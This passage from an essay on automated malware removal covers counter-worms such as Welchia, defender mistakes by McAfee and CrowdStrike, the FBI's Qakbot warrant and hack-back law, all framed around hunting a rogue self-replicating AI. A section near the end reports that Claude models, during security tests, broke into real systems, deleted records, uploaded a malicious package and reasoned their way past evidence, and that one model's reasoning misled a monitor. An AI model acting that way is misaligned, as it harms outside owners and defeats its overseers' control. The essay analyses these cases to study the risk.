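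The network outage was partial. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that people could still use the programs on their own computers, but many lost email and internet access. About 5,000 computers were still affected on 21 August, and technicians had to visit some remote sites in person. By the next day, about 95% of the network was working.

Other accounts give higher figures. *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (Weaver, 2003) repeats a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. A Marine Corps official told Route Fifty that the worm had not breached the Marines' systems, which were still mostly on a separate network, but people have counted the Marines among the victims because the affected network was called the Navy Marine Corps Intranet.

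The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* reports that the airline's check-in counters and call centres were disrupted on 19 August, but its flight operations were not. Security experts told the paper that Welchia added to network traffic by making many computers on a network download the patch at once. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* adds that passengers in Vancouver had to check in manually. In Kentucky the worm affected hundreds, perhaps thousands, of state computers, including some that handled food stamps and child support.

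In September Welchia reached the State Department, and for about nine hours American consulates could not check visa applicants against a database of suspected terrorists and criminals. Consulates issued no visas until the checks resumed. One spokesperson said in Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* that the department had detected the worm in the database system itself. Another, in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, denied this and said the department had cut the system off as a precaution.

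Welchia also caused the first confirmed infection of cash machines. Poulsen (2003) reports in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* that it infected Diebold machines at two financial institutions. The infected machines scanned for other machines to infect so aggressively that the banks' security systems cut them off. Diebold had failed to install a patch more than a month old, and would not say how many machines went down.

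A Diebold executive knew of no cash machines that Blaster had infected. Welchia probably had little or no Blaster to remove from those machines or from the Navy's network. Supporters of counter-worms can reply that both were vulnerable and that something worse might have come along. But the Navy was within days of patching its computers, and Welchia's author had no way of knowing that.

### Whether Welchia did any good

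Administrators, computer owners and network filters had already reduced Blaster's spread by the time the counter-worm Welchia arrived. At the peak, a monitor covering one in every 256 internet addresses recorded nearly 15,000 machines an hour scanning for others to infect. That number began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved about every 12 hours for four days. On 18 August Symantec told Naraine that Blaster was spreading at about 15% of its peak rate.

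Blaster did not die out, though, so there were still infections for Welchia to remove. A year later the monitor recorded up to 500 infected machines an hour, about 3% of the peak. Nearly three-quarters of the networks they were on had shown no sign of Blaster during the outbreak, so Blaster was still infecting unpatched machines.

People were much slower to get rid of Welchia than Blaster. Van Dussen (2004), a network operator, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that only 20–30% of infected machines had been cleaned by the end of 2003. Lewinski (2004) reports in *Nachi (was Re* that Welchia accounted for about half of all incoming traffic flows at his company until the worm expired. One reason for the slow cleanup may be that Blaster often made computers restart, which owners noticed. Welchia removed Blaster and so stopped the restarts that would have prompted owners to act.

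Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* quotes a Symantec director who said the worm was preventing administrators from dealing with Blaster.

The best evidence in Welchia's favour comes from January 2004, when most copies removed themselves. If the patches they installed had usually failed, Blaster should have spread back onto those machines quickly, since it had doubled every nine minutes in its first hours. But the monitor's count of Blaster infections hardly changed that month. This suggests that many of the patches worked, although Microsoft released its own removal tool at the same time, which makes the comparison less clear.

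Even a successful patch could be temporary. eWeek reports that Microsoft was still removing at least 500 copies of Blaster a day in late 2005. A Microsoft manager thought many were on computers whose owners had reinstalled Windows from the original discs, which removed the patch.

Nobody seems to have counted how many machines Welchia cleaned, or how many of them stayed clean. It probably patched the vulnerability on a large number of neglected computers, but it also caused more than four months of network congestion, which affected even people who had never had Blaster. The harm seems to have outweighed the benefit, especially as Blaster's planned attack on a Microsoft website had already failed.

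These may have been one programmer's mistakes, and a slower scanner and a properly tested patch might have avoided most of them, but the programmer had no way to correct them after releasing the worm. The only limit was the expiry date, which worked fairly well. In *Welchia Worm vs. Policy Makers*, Corll (2004) set a test computer's clock to 1 January 2004 and restarted it. The worm left some entries behind but stopped flooding the network. An expiry date in September 2003 would have prevented most of the congestion.

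The date applied only to the original version. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reports that a new variant appeared on 12 February 2004 and removed a different worm, Mydoom. Three antivirus researchers suggested calling such programs "jealous" worms instead of good ones.

### How most removals can be wrong

Welchia probably stopped few harmless programs, because it identified its target by the name "msblast", which few harmless programs share. If the target looks different on each machine, the hunter needs a looser test, and false positives become a much bigger danger.

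Suppose that there are a billion machines and 100,000 of them are infected. A detector catches 99% of the infected machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It therefore flags

100,000 × 0.99 = 99,000 infected machines

999,900,000 × 0.001 = 999,900 clean machines

When only one machine in 10,000 is infected, a detector that wrongly flags one clean machine in a thousand raises about ten false alarms for every infected machine. If the hunter acts on every alarm, about 91% of its removals are wrong.

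With 100 million machines infected, fewer than 1% of the same detector's removals would be wrong, but with only 1,000 infected, 99.9% would be. The share of wrong removals therefore rises as the hunter clears infections, which makes the last few copies the most dangerous to hunt automatically. People could switch the hunter off at that point and accept a few surviving copies, though this would be riskier with a self-replicating AI.

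One solution is a much more accurate detector. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about half of the removals would be wrong. Methods that flag anything unfamiliar, such as negative selection, are unlikely to reach a rate that low.

A second check helps far more, provided it is independent of the first. If it is equally accurate and the hunter acts only when both agree, the hunter removes something from 98,010 infected machines and only about 1,000 clean ones, so about 1% of the removals are wrong. But the hunter also misses 1,990 infected machines instead of 1,000.

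If the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, most of this benefit disappears:

| How often the second check repeats a false positive | Clean machines affected | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 99,990 | 50% |
| 50% | 499,950 | 84% |
| 100% (the same check twice) | 999,900 | 91% |

Two scanners that compare files with the same list of signatures would be near the bottom of the table. Combining a file scan with network evidence should do better, because an ordinary program that resembles malware is unlikely to attack other machines.

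A hunter can also avoid the problem by examining only machines already under suspicion, as the FBI did with Qakbot and CRClean was designed to do. If half of the suspects are infected, about one in a thousand of the same detector's removals is wrong. But this method misses copies that do nothing to raise suspicion.

False alarms about whole outbreaks may be even worse. Weaver and Ellis warn that a false alarm could be catastrophic if it launched a ready-made counter-worm. Even the best detectors of 2006 would have launched more than 365 counter-worms a year against outbreaks that did not exist.

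### When authorised defenders do the damage

A single mistake can affect every machine of a certain type at once, even when the defender has permission to be on those machines. The calculation doesn't account for this because it treats false positives as randomly scattered.

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent customers a routine update that misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many basic services, as a virus. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the scanner deleted or quarantined the file, and the computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. At the University of Michigan's hospitals and medical school, about 8,000 of 25,000 computers crashed, and hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective operations.

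McAfee withdrew the update after about four hours and estimated it had affected less than half a percent of its business customers. The company said it had recently changed its testing procedure and had not tested the update on computers running Service Pack 3 with the current version of its scanner. Many of the damaged computers had no network connection and could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

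Malware often imitates svchost.exe, which helps explain how a scanner could get this wrong. Welchia itself placed a file with that name in a different folder from the real one. According to Microsoft, the file was a copy of Windows' own file-transfer program. A hunter that checked only names would delete the wrong svchost.exe, and checking only contents would turn up an ordinary Microsoft program, so the hunter would have to check the file's location.

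On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure without mistaking anything for malware. Its Falcon software runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. That day the company sent out new rules for detecting attackers who misuse named pipes, the kind of channel Qakbot's parts used to communicate. One rule needed a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it went outside its permitted memory and Windows crashed.

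Earlier rules had accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so testing had not exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's automatic check of the new rules also had a bug and approved them. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

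CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, whereas Welchia ran for four and a half months. But withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already received it. Many crashed every time they started, until someone started them in a special mode and deleted the file. A hunter therefore needs both a stop command and a way to undo its changes, and the undo has to work on a machine that no longer starts normally or has no network.

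Releasing the rules in stages would have helped more. CrowdStrike sent them to all its customers at once. If it had first sent them to 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed roughly 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company afterwards adopted staged releases. An hour's wait would be too long against a worm as fast as Slammer, but the copies of an AI replicator that doubles every three days would grow by only about 6% during even a six-hour trial.

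### Whether AI agents would make fewer mistakes

An AI agent could inspect a machine before acting, which McAfee's scanner could not usefully do. The agent could notice that svchost.exe was in its proper folder, that Windows depended on it, and perhaps that the computer belonged to a hospital. It could also test a removal on a copy of the system first. If a rogue AI's copies resemble legitimate AI servers, this sort of judgement may be the only way to tell the two apart.

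Inspection can also do harm, because an agent has to break into a stranger's computer to examine it. The agent may also devise a different removal procedure for each machine, so nobody can test the procedure in advance. McAfee's engineers could reproduce their mistake and publish one correction for everyone, but if thousands of agents each broke something different, people might have to work out every repair separately.

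The more serious worry is that the agents would all make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies of one model tend to make the same choices in similar situations. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting a software project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents that could talk to each other had to create something impressive, and over half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

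These examples are harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage a queue of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Many of them checked the queue about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Welchia's pings had much the same effect, but its author had written the fault into every copy, while each of these agents chose to check that often on its own.

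If a hunter asks another copy of the same model to confirm its target, this second check may therefore change almost nothing, as in the rows near the bottom of the table above. Anthropic did not test agents on identifying malware, so nobody yet knows which row would apply. The company expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different information and will not all be the same model. Hunters on different machines would see different things, but svchost.exe is on every Windows computer, so a misunderstanding about a file like that would occur everywhere.

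Letting the agents discuss each case may not help either. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions where the facts given to all of them favoured the wrong option, while facts given only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In a group of hunters, the agent that noticed the hospital's name might never mention it, or might give way to the others. Collecting each agent's verdict before it sees the others' would be safer.

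A rogue AI could also deliberately mislead its hunters. In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. The agents had not been told that a scout might be unreliable, so a hunter that had been warned might do better. But the scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could compare them to catch the liar, which a hunter could not do if its only evidence were the records on an infected machine.

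Agents that share a model can still find different flaws if they work differently. In Anthropic's comparison of cooperating and solitary agents, the solitary agents searched assigned sections of code, while the cooperating ones chose where to look. The solitary agents found 21 flaws and the cooperating ones, which processed far more text, found 266, with only 12 in common. So a second check might be more useful if it started from different evidence, such as network traffic instead of files. Using a model from a different developer, as Anderson recommends for monitoring, should reduce shared mistakes further, though models trained on much the same text may still share some.

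An unsure agent could suspend a program instead of deleting it, then wait for a person or a different model to review it. Somayaji and Forrest's pH similarly limited the harm from false alarms by slowing programs down. A suspended AI cannot copy itself, and a harmless program can resume once somebody spots the mistake. But with the detector in the example, a hunter would still suspend programs on about a million clean machines, nearly an eighth of the number that CrowdStrike crashed. People could not safely do without some of those programs for an hour.

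## Authority: who may enter a machine to clean it?

A program that hunts rogue software could be illegal even if it never made a mistake. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access someone's computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Sending a program that intentionally damages a computer is a separate crime. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Neither offence requires malice, so someone who releases a worm that changes a password or shuts down Telnet, as Wifatch did, arguably commits both. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also forbids unauthorised access whatever the motive, and Germany's criminal code punishes anyone who unlawfully deletes or alters another person's data.

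In 1998 the American security consultant Max Butler broke into US military and other government computers with a program that closed the security hole it had used. He pleaded guilty and received an 18-month prison sentence in 2001. His program also left a back door for him, so the case is little guide to how a court would treat a purely helpful worm.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines to include correcting a flaw as well as testing for one. Someone who writes a careful counter-worm might cite this policy, but it covers only work designed to avoid any harm, which is hard to claim for a program that spreads by itself among strangers' machines. The policy also doesn't bind other countries' prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026),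 a law firm's briefing, notes that anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA violation may sue.

### What the owner loses when the cleaning works

Even if a cleanup removes the malware and breaks nothing, the owner can lose the chance to decide what to do and when. A hospital may want to schedule any change to its computers, and a security researcher may be running the malware on purpose.

The owner may also lose evidence of how the malware got in and what it took. An owner who never hears about the infection has no reason to change stolen passwords or look for other malware, and a company can't report a data breach it doesn't know about.

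Finally, the owner no longer knows what state the machine is in. An administrator who finds unexplained changes can't easily tell whether the intruder or the cleaner made them. A careful administrator may reinstall everything, which could take more work than the removal saved.

All three losses are smaller if whoever cleans the machine promptly tells the owner exactly what they changed. A court can order the police to do this, but it cannot compel an anonymous worm author.

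### One warrant for computers in many districts

The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigations by US law enforcement agencies. The authorisation usually comes from a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Before December 2016, a judge could generally issue warrants only for property in the judge's own district. There are 94 federal districts, so cleaning a large botnet might have taken dozens of warrants.

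The 2016 amendment lets one judge approve remote searches in other districts when somebody has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or when the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers in five or more districts. The second condition matters for botnets. The judge must sit in a district where "activities related to a crime may have occurred", according to the rule as quoted in an FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department.

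The FBI used the rule early on against Joanap, a botnet whose machines received commands from one another. The court order, which the Justice Department also published, let FBI computers join the botnet as peers. Infected machines then connected to the FBI computers, revealing their own addresses, and sent their lists of other peers. The FBI could thus map the botnet without deleting anything.

In 2021 the FBI went much further. Hackers had used newly discovered flaws in Microsoft Exchange email software to plant web shells on servers that organisations ran themselves. A web shell is a small script that lets an intruder run commands through a web browser. Microsoft published patches in March, and many owners removed the shells themselves, but hundreds were still there in April. A federal court in Houston allowed the FBI to connect to those servers through the intruders' web shells, copy each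 shell as evidence and command the server to delete it. The command specified the file's exact location to avoid deleting anything else.

The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so unpatched servers were still open to the same attack. It tried to notify owners by email, or through their internet providers if it couldn't find a public email address. The operation was closer to a counter-worm than the Qakbot removal was, because the FBI went to each server instead of waiting for infected machines to request instructions. Unlike a counter-worm, however, the FBI's program did not copy itself, and the FBI knew which servers it was entering.

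### What the Qakbot warrant allowed

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) covers computers in the United States that had Qakbot on them and were in contact with the botnet. It doesn't name a single owner. It let the FBI:

- search those computers remotely, at any hour;
- copy the encryption keys and server lists that Qakbot used;
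- copy the internet addresses and routing information needed to tell whether the criminals still controlled a computer;
- wait up to 30 days before notifying the owners.

The warrant did not let the FBI take physical property or copy anything else. It also did not let the FBI change how the computers worked, "except as provided in the accompanying affidavit".

The operation relied mostly on that exception. The warrant's list of what to search for and seize does not include deleting Qakbot, and Rule 41 covers only searching, seizing and copying. The permission to install the uninstaller comes from the FBI agent's affidavit, which the warrant incorporates by reference. Prosecutors can plausibly argue that deleting a criminal's tool is a way of seizing it, but no appeals court seems to have tested that argument. Only the government appears before the judge when it applies for a warrant, and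 an owner whose computer works better afterwards has little reason to sue.

The case for searching each machine was stronger because, as the U.S. Department of Justice told the judge, only infected computers had the keys to communicate with the botnet's servers.

Accounts conflict on whether the FBI would notify the owners. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) quotes an unnamed FBI source who said that victims would not be told their devices had been infected or that the FBI had fixed them. But the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that it planned to notify them. It asked to delay notice because Qakbot's operators might find out early and could then destroy evidence or flee. The department publicly announced the operation eight days after the judge signed the warrant, which removed most of the reason for the delay.

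The U.S. Department of Justice announcement lists Microsoft, Shadowserver and the password-checking site Have I Been Pwned among the partners helping with notification. But an internet address identifies a connection rather than a computer or its owner, so many owners probably never learned that the FBI had been on their computer.

### Objections to mass warrants

Civil-liberties groups, Senator Ron Wyden and companies such as Google opposed the 2016 amendment before it took effect. They warned that it would let a single judge approve the hacking of thousands or even millions of computers, most of which would belong to victims of the crime. They also warned that prosecutors might choose a district where they expected a friendly judge, and that the government's software might damage the machines it entered. Wyden introduced a bill to block the change, but Congress let the amendment take effect.

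The Justice Department replied that the amendment only changed which judge could hear an application. It said prosecutors still had to show probable cause, and that filing the same papers in 94 districts would not protect anybody's privacy. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafted the amendment left constitutional questions, such as how precisely a warrant must describe the computers, to the courts.

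Techdirt objected that the five-page Qakbot warrant in effect authorised a search of every computer that received the FBI's software. This is correct, and about 200,000 computers is a lot for one warrant to cover. Techdirt also objected that the warrant said little about probable cause, but this overlooks the affidavit, which sets out the evidence over a dozen pages.

The department's best answer is that each search was very narrow. The judge had to rely on the FBI's own tests to confirm this, because Eckardt's independent analysis came only after the uninstaller had run. A court could get more assurance by having an independent expert examine the program first. Such a review would be easy for a small uninstaller but much harder for an AI agent that writes new commands on every machine.

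### When the infected machine is abroad

The Qakbot warrant applied only to computers in the United States, but the uninstaller also reached computers abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice told the judge that computers "throughout the world" would download it, and about 500,000 of the 700,000 infected computers were in other countries.

American law is fairly relaxed about searching computers abroad. The Justice Department told the committee drafting the 2016 amendment that the change did not purport to authorise such searches. But the FBI may not have needed a warrant for them, because in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, did not apply to a search of a foreigner's property in Mexico.

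International law is stricter. Police generally may not act on another country's territory without its consent, and the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law governs cyber operations, applies this rule to computers too. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, lets police reach data abroad if the data is public or if somebody entitled to disclose it agrees, but it does not mention deleting software.

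France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia took part in the Qakbot operation, so they presumably agreed to the malware's removal from machines on their own territory. The published documents give no legal basis for removing it from machines in other countries.

The FBI could defend itself by pointing out that governments disagree about how far sovereignty protects computers. France has said that breaking into French systems may violate its sovereignty, while Britain accepts the ban on intervening in another state's affairs but denies that international law has a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. The argument that the infected computers contacted the FBI's server, and the server only answered, is weaker because Qakbot made the contact without the owner's knowledge and the uninstaller ran on the owner's machine.

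In practice, governments have become more willing to clean computers in other countries. In 2011 the United States sent its command to stop Coreflood only to American computers. By 2019 French gendarmes were removing Retadup from computers that were mostly outside France. No government seems to have protested publicly about that operation or the one against Qakbot, which is some evidence that governments accept harmless removals of criminal malware. It would be rash to expect the same reaction to a removal that broke a foreign hospital's computers, or to a foreign AI agent that explored them.

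Sekoia, the company that took over the abandoned PlugX server, offered national authorities a "sovereign disinfection", in which each country could decide whether to clean the machines on its own networks. This respects national jurisdiction but leaves machines infected wherever a government says no or never replies.

### Germany and Japan

In January 2021 Germany's federal police, the BKA, helped cut infected computers off from Emotet's operators by replacing the malware on them. They did so without a law written for such operations. The BKA described the replacement as a way to preserve evidence, because it quarantined Emotet and made the infected computers report to a police server. The federal cybersecurity agency then passed the computers' addresses to internet providers so they could warn their customers.

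German lawyers doubted that this was enough. The code of criminal procedure lets police search for evidence and seize it, but altering software on victims' computers looks more like preventing danger, a job that the constitution leaves mostly to the states. Germany's Constitutional Court has also recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems since 2008. Supporters could reply that the criminals had already violated that right and the police were restoring it. The government later proposed giving federal agencies clearer powers against cyberattacks, which suggests that the existing ones were at least uncertain.

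Japan wrote the power into law first, when its parliament passed active cyber defence legislation in May 2025, to take effect in stages by 2027. If an attack threatens serious harm, designated police officers may order the administrator of a computer involved in it to act, or may enter the computer themselves and neutralise the threat. The Self-Defence Forces can do so in the most serious cases. Officers normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they can inform it afterwards. If the computer is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.

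The Japanese law explicitly covers changing the contents of a computer and entering one in another country, both of which the American warrants leave vague. Its emergency procedure would also work better against a fast worm than applying for a warrant. But consulting Japan's own foreign minister does not secure the other country's consent, and the commission can do little about a mistaken removal that it learns about only afterwards.

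### Private companies that want to hack back

American companies have long asked for permission to "hack back", which means entering the computers of whoever attacked them. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version became law. It would have let companies that first told the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or destroy their own stolen files without facing criminal charges under the CFAA.

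The bill would have been little use for cleaning up a botnet anyway. Nearly all the computers in a botnet belong to people other than the attacker, and on those computers a company could have done only what it needed to trace the attack.

Other politicians want to revive letters of marque, government licences that once let private ships capture foreign vessels. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the United States last issued one in 1815. It uses the phrase "wonderfully broad" for a 2025 bill named after scam farms, where criminals force people to run online frauds. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, announces a July 2026 bill that would let the president license private operators against cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries.

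The Senate's version of the annual defence bill takes a more conventional approach. It would let the Pentagon pay a private firm to break into computers and keep access to them, according to *Section 1604* (Karpf, 2026).

President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) on 12 August without waiting for Congress. It sets up a program in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. The departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses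 if it breaks its contract.

This is closer to government hacking by contractors than to hacking back. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) likewise finds no apparent permission for companies to act independently.

The program would do little for infected machines in the United States. A company that finds it has accidentally entered a computer in the country, or one abroad that an American controls, must stop, limit the intrusion and report it. Deliberately entering such a computer would still need any court approval the law requires, so cleaning American victims' computers would probably take a warrant, as it did with Qakbot.

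The program would also be poorly suited to hunting a rogue AI. The memorandum allows operations only against foreign groups that commit cybercrime, which seems to exclude an AI with nobody behind it. Getting written approval for every operation would also be slow for a hunter that had to choose its next machine within minutes. The memorandum calls for automation "wherever appropriate", but the two officials still have to review each plan.

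Choosing targets may be difficult even when they are ordinary gangs. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that separating criminals from groups tied to a state could take months of intelligence work. The presidential memorandum shortens this work by treating a group as independent unless clear intelligence shows that it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. This makes a company more likely to attack a state's hackers by mistake.

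Companies also worry about being sued or prosecuted. Cooley considers it unclear whether the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement covers contractors, who might have to argue the point in court after something went wrong. A contract with the US government does not protect them from the hacking laws of the country where the target is. CSIS recommends a list of permitted targets, temporary legal protection from Congress and a small pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

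Geller (2026) reports in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that the program would benefit all Americans. Its operating procedures were due by 11 October. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how it would pay companies or protect them.

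### An agent that judges for itself where it may go

In all these arrangements, a person decides which machines a program may enter. An AI agent chasing a rogue AI would have to make some of those decisions itself, and there is now some evidence of how agents make them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the break-ins described earlier, in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests that they had been told were simulations. It had by then found four such incidents. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target, and the prompt did not tell it which systems it was allowed to attack. Seven runs were involved, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work:

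- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with a name like its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it could reach it from the test network. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
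- **An internal research model** broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and could not.

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that this explanation gave too much weight to the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that the environment was simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

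A hunter would face the same kind of judgement on every machine. It might have to decide whether a server is infected, whether it is in a country that has consented and whether the owner has agreed. If it can finish its job only when the answer is yes, it may interpret the evidence to reach that answer, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The other problem it found was a willingness to cause harm to finish a task, which it calls recklessness.

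The Opus 4.7 case is more encouraging. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A hunter with clear written limits would probably behave better than these models, which had none. But Opus 4.7 hardly ever checked whether it had permission, so its operators would have to tell it the limits. It also treated being able to reach a system as permission to enter it, and a program built to break into machines can reach many systems.

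Newer models do better, but not well enough to make such decisions alone. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models always said first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

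Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a model that sees only the evidence and has no task to finish might be a better judge of whether the hunter may enter. When the company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The judge should probably not see the hunter's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning, was persuaded by it that nothing was real, and so missed the attack.

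Anthropic had switched off its anti-hacking classifiers for the tests. They would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which is reassuring for ordinary users of Claude, but anyone who wanted a hunter to break into infected machines would have to switch them off again.

The hunter's operators could instead keep a list of permitted machines or networks outside the model and block connections to anything else, much as the Toronto team confined its worm. A judge could read the list, and a foreign government could add its own networks or refuse. But the hunter would have to stop whenever its target moved to an unlisted machine. The copies in the Palisade trial crossed three borders in under three hours, so four governments would have had to agree in advance for a hunter to follow them all the way.

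## Escalation: what happens when programs fight

A hunter with permission and the right target can still make matters worse if the people behind the target respond with something harder to remove. The best-known example is a fight in early 2004 between the people who wrote the email worms MyDoom, Bagle and Netsky.

### The worm war of 2004

MyDoom and Bagle appeared in January 2004. Netsky followed in mid-February, within days of the Welchia variant that removed MyDoom. According to the antivirus company Kaspersky, Netsky deleted the known versions of MyDoom from the computers it infected, and its author later made it delete Bagle too.

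New versions of all three worms appeared quickly. The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004) counted nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky in the six days to 3 March, as well as a version of MyDoom that Netsky could not disable. On 3 March, Kaspersky saw five new variants in three hours. The worms' writers also left each other messages in their code. eWeek's *Virus Spitfires* (2004) quotes one from Bagle that told Netsky's author not to "ruine our bussiness" and asked, "wanna start a war?"

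Many of these versions may have been aimed at antivirus companies rather than at Netsky. Mikko Hypponen of the antivirus company F-Secure says in iTnews' *Bagle, Netsky and MyDoom feud at your expense* that Bagle's author was apparently watching how fast the companies detected each version, then immediately releasing an altered one. A scanner and a rival worm both look for versions they already know, so one alteration can defeat both. The altered MyDoom is better evidence of a reply to Netsky, though The Register calls it only an "apparent response". An antivirus executive suggested to The Register that the apparent feud might be a well-organised cover for what the worm writers really intended.

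That became less likely in May, when German police arrested an 18-year-old, Sven Jaschan. CBS News reports that he told officials he had first meant Netsky to remove MyDoom and Bagle from infected computers. He kept developing it, and then modified it to create Sasser. If he told the truth, his attempt to remove two worms led to a worse one within three months. Sasser made computers crash and restart, and DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005) says that it reached as many as 18 million computers in less than a week.

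IT Pro's *Criminal gangs engage in turf war over botnets* credits the arrest with ending the war. The arrest did not remove the copies of Netsky already in circulation, and nobody could call them back. *Viruses Crowd Internet in 2004* (Gray, 2004) reports that Netsky had more than 30 versions, five of which made the security company Sophos's top ten for the year. One version was still fourth in F-Secure's statistics almost 16 months after its release. In the first half of 2005, a quarter of all virus reports to Sophos concerned Netsky, according to Internet News' *No Jail Time For Sasser, Netsky Author*.

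The fight harmed computer users and companies. eWeek's *Beating the Bagle, Netsky Plague* (2004) reports that, at its peak, one version of Netsky was in one of every 19 emails that the filtering company MessageLabs checked. Kaspersky attributes 80–90% of malicious traffic in March and April to the leading versions of the three worms. DW's *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (2004) reports that prosecutors heard from 143 people and organisations that had suffered damage. Jaschan received a suspended sentence of 21 months. Nobody seems to have counted how many infections Netsky removed. It spread by email to anyone, so many of its victims had presumably never had MyDoom or Bagle.

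### Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot

From 2016, three programs competed for routers, cameras and video recorders with weak passwords. The operators of one, Mirai, used these devices to flood websites with traffic. According to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, Mirai shut down the programs that accept remote logins on each device it infected, so that nobody else could get in that way. It also stopped any rival malware it recognised, including other versions of Mirai.

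Many other versions of Mirai soon appeared because its source code became public at the end of September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many operators were competing. By mid-October newer versions had overtaken the original. But the rivalry did not reduce the number of infected devices, which stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the autumn and briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after one version began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Trend Micro's *Worm War*, about a later contest of this kind, points out that the owners lose control of their devices whichever criminal wins.

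Hajime, a worm discovered in October 2016, tried to log in to devices with the same default passwords as Mirai, plus two more. It then blocked four ports that malware often used, including some used by Mirai, and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be just "a white hat, securing some systems." Symantec agreed that blocking the ports made a device safer, but the author kept a back door, and the protection disappeared whenever the device restarted. Symantec compared the result to the film *Groundhog Day*, because a device could belong to Mirai one day, to Hajime after the next restart, and then to some other worm.

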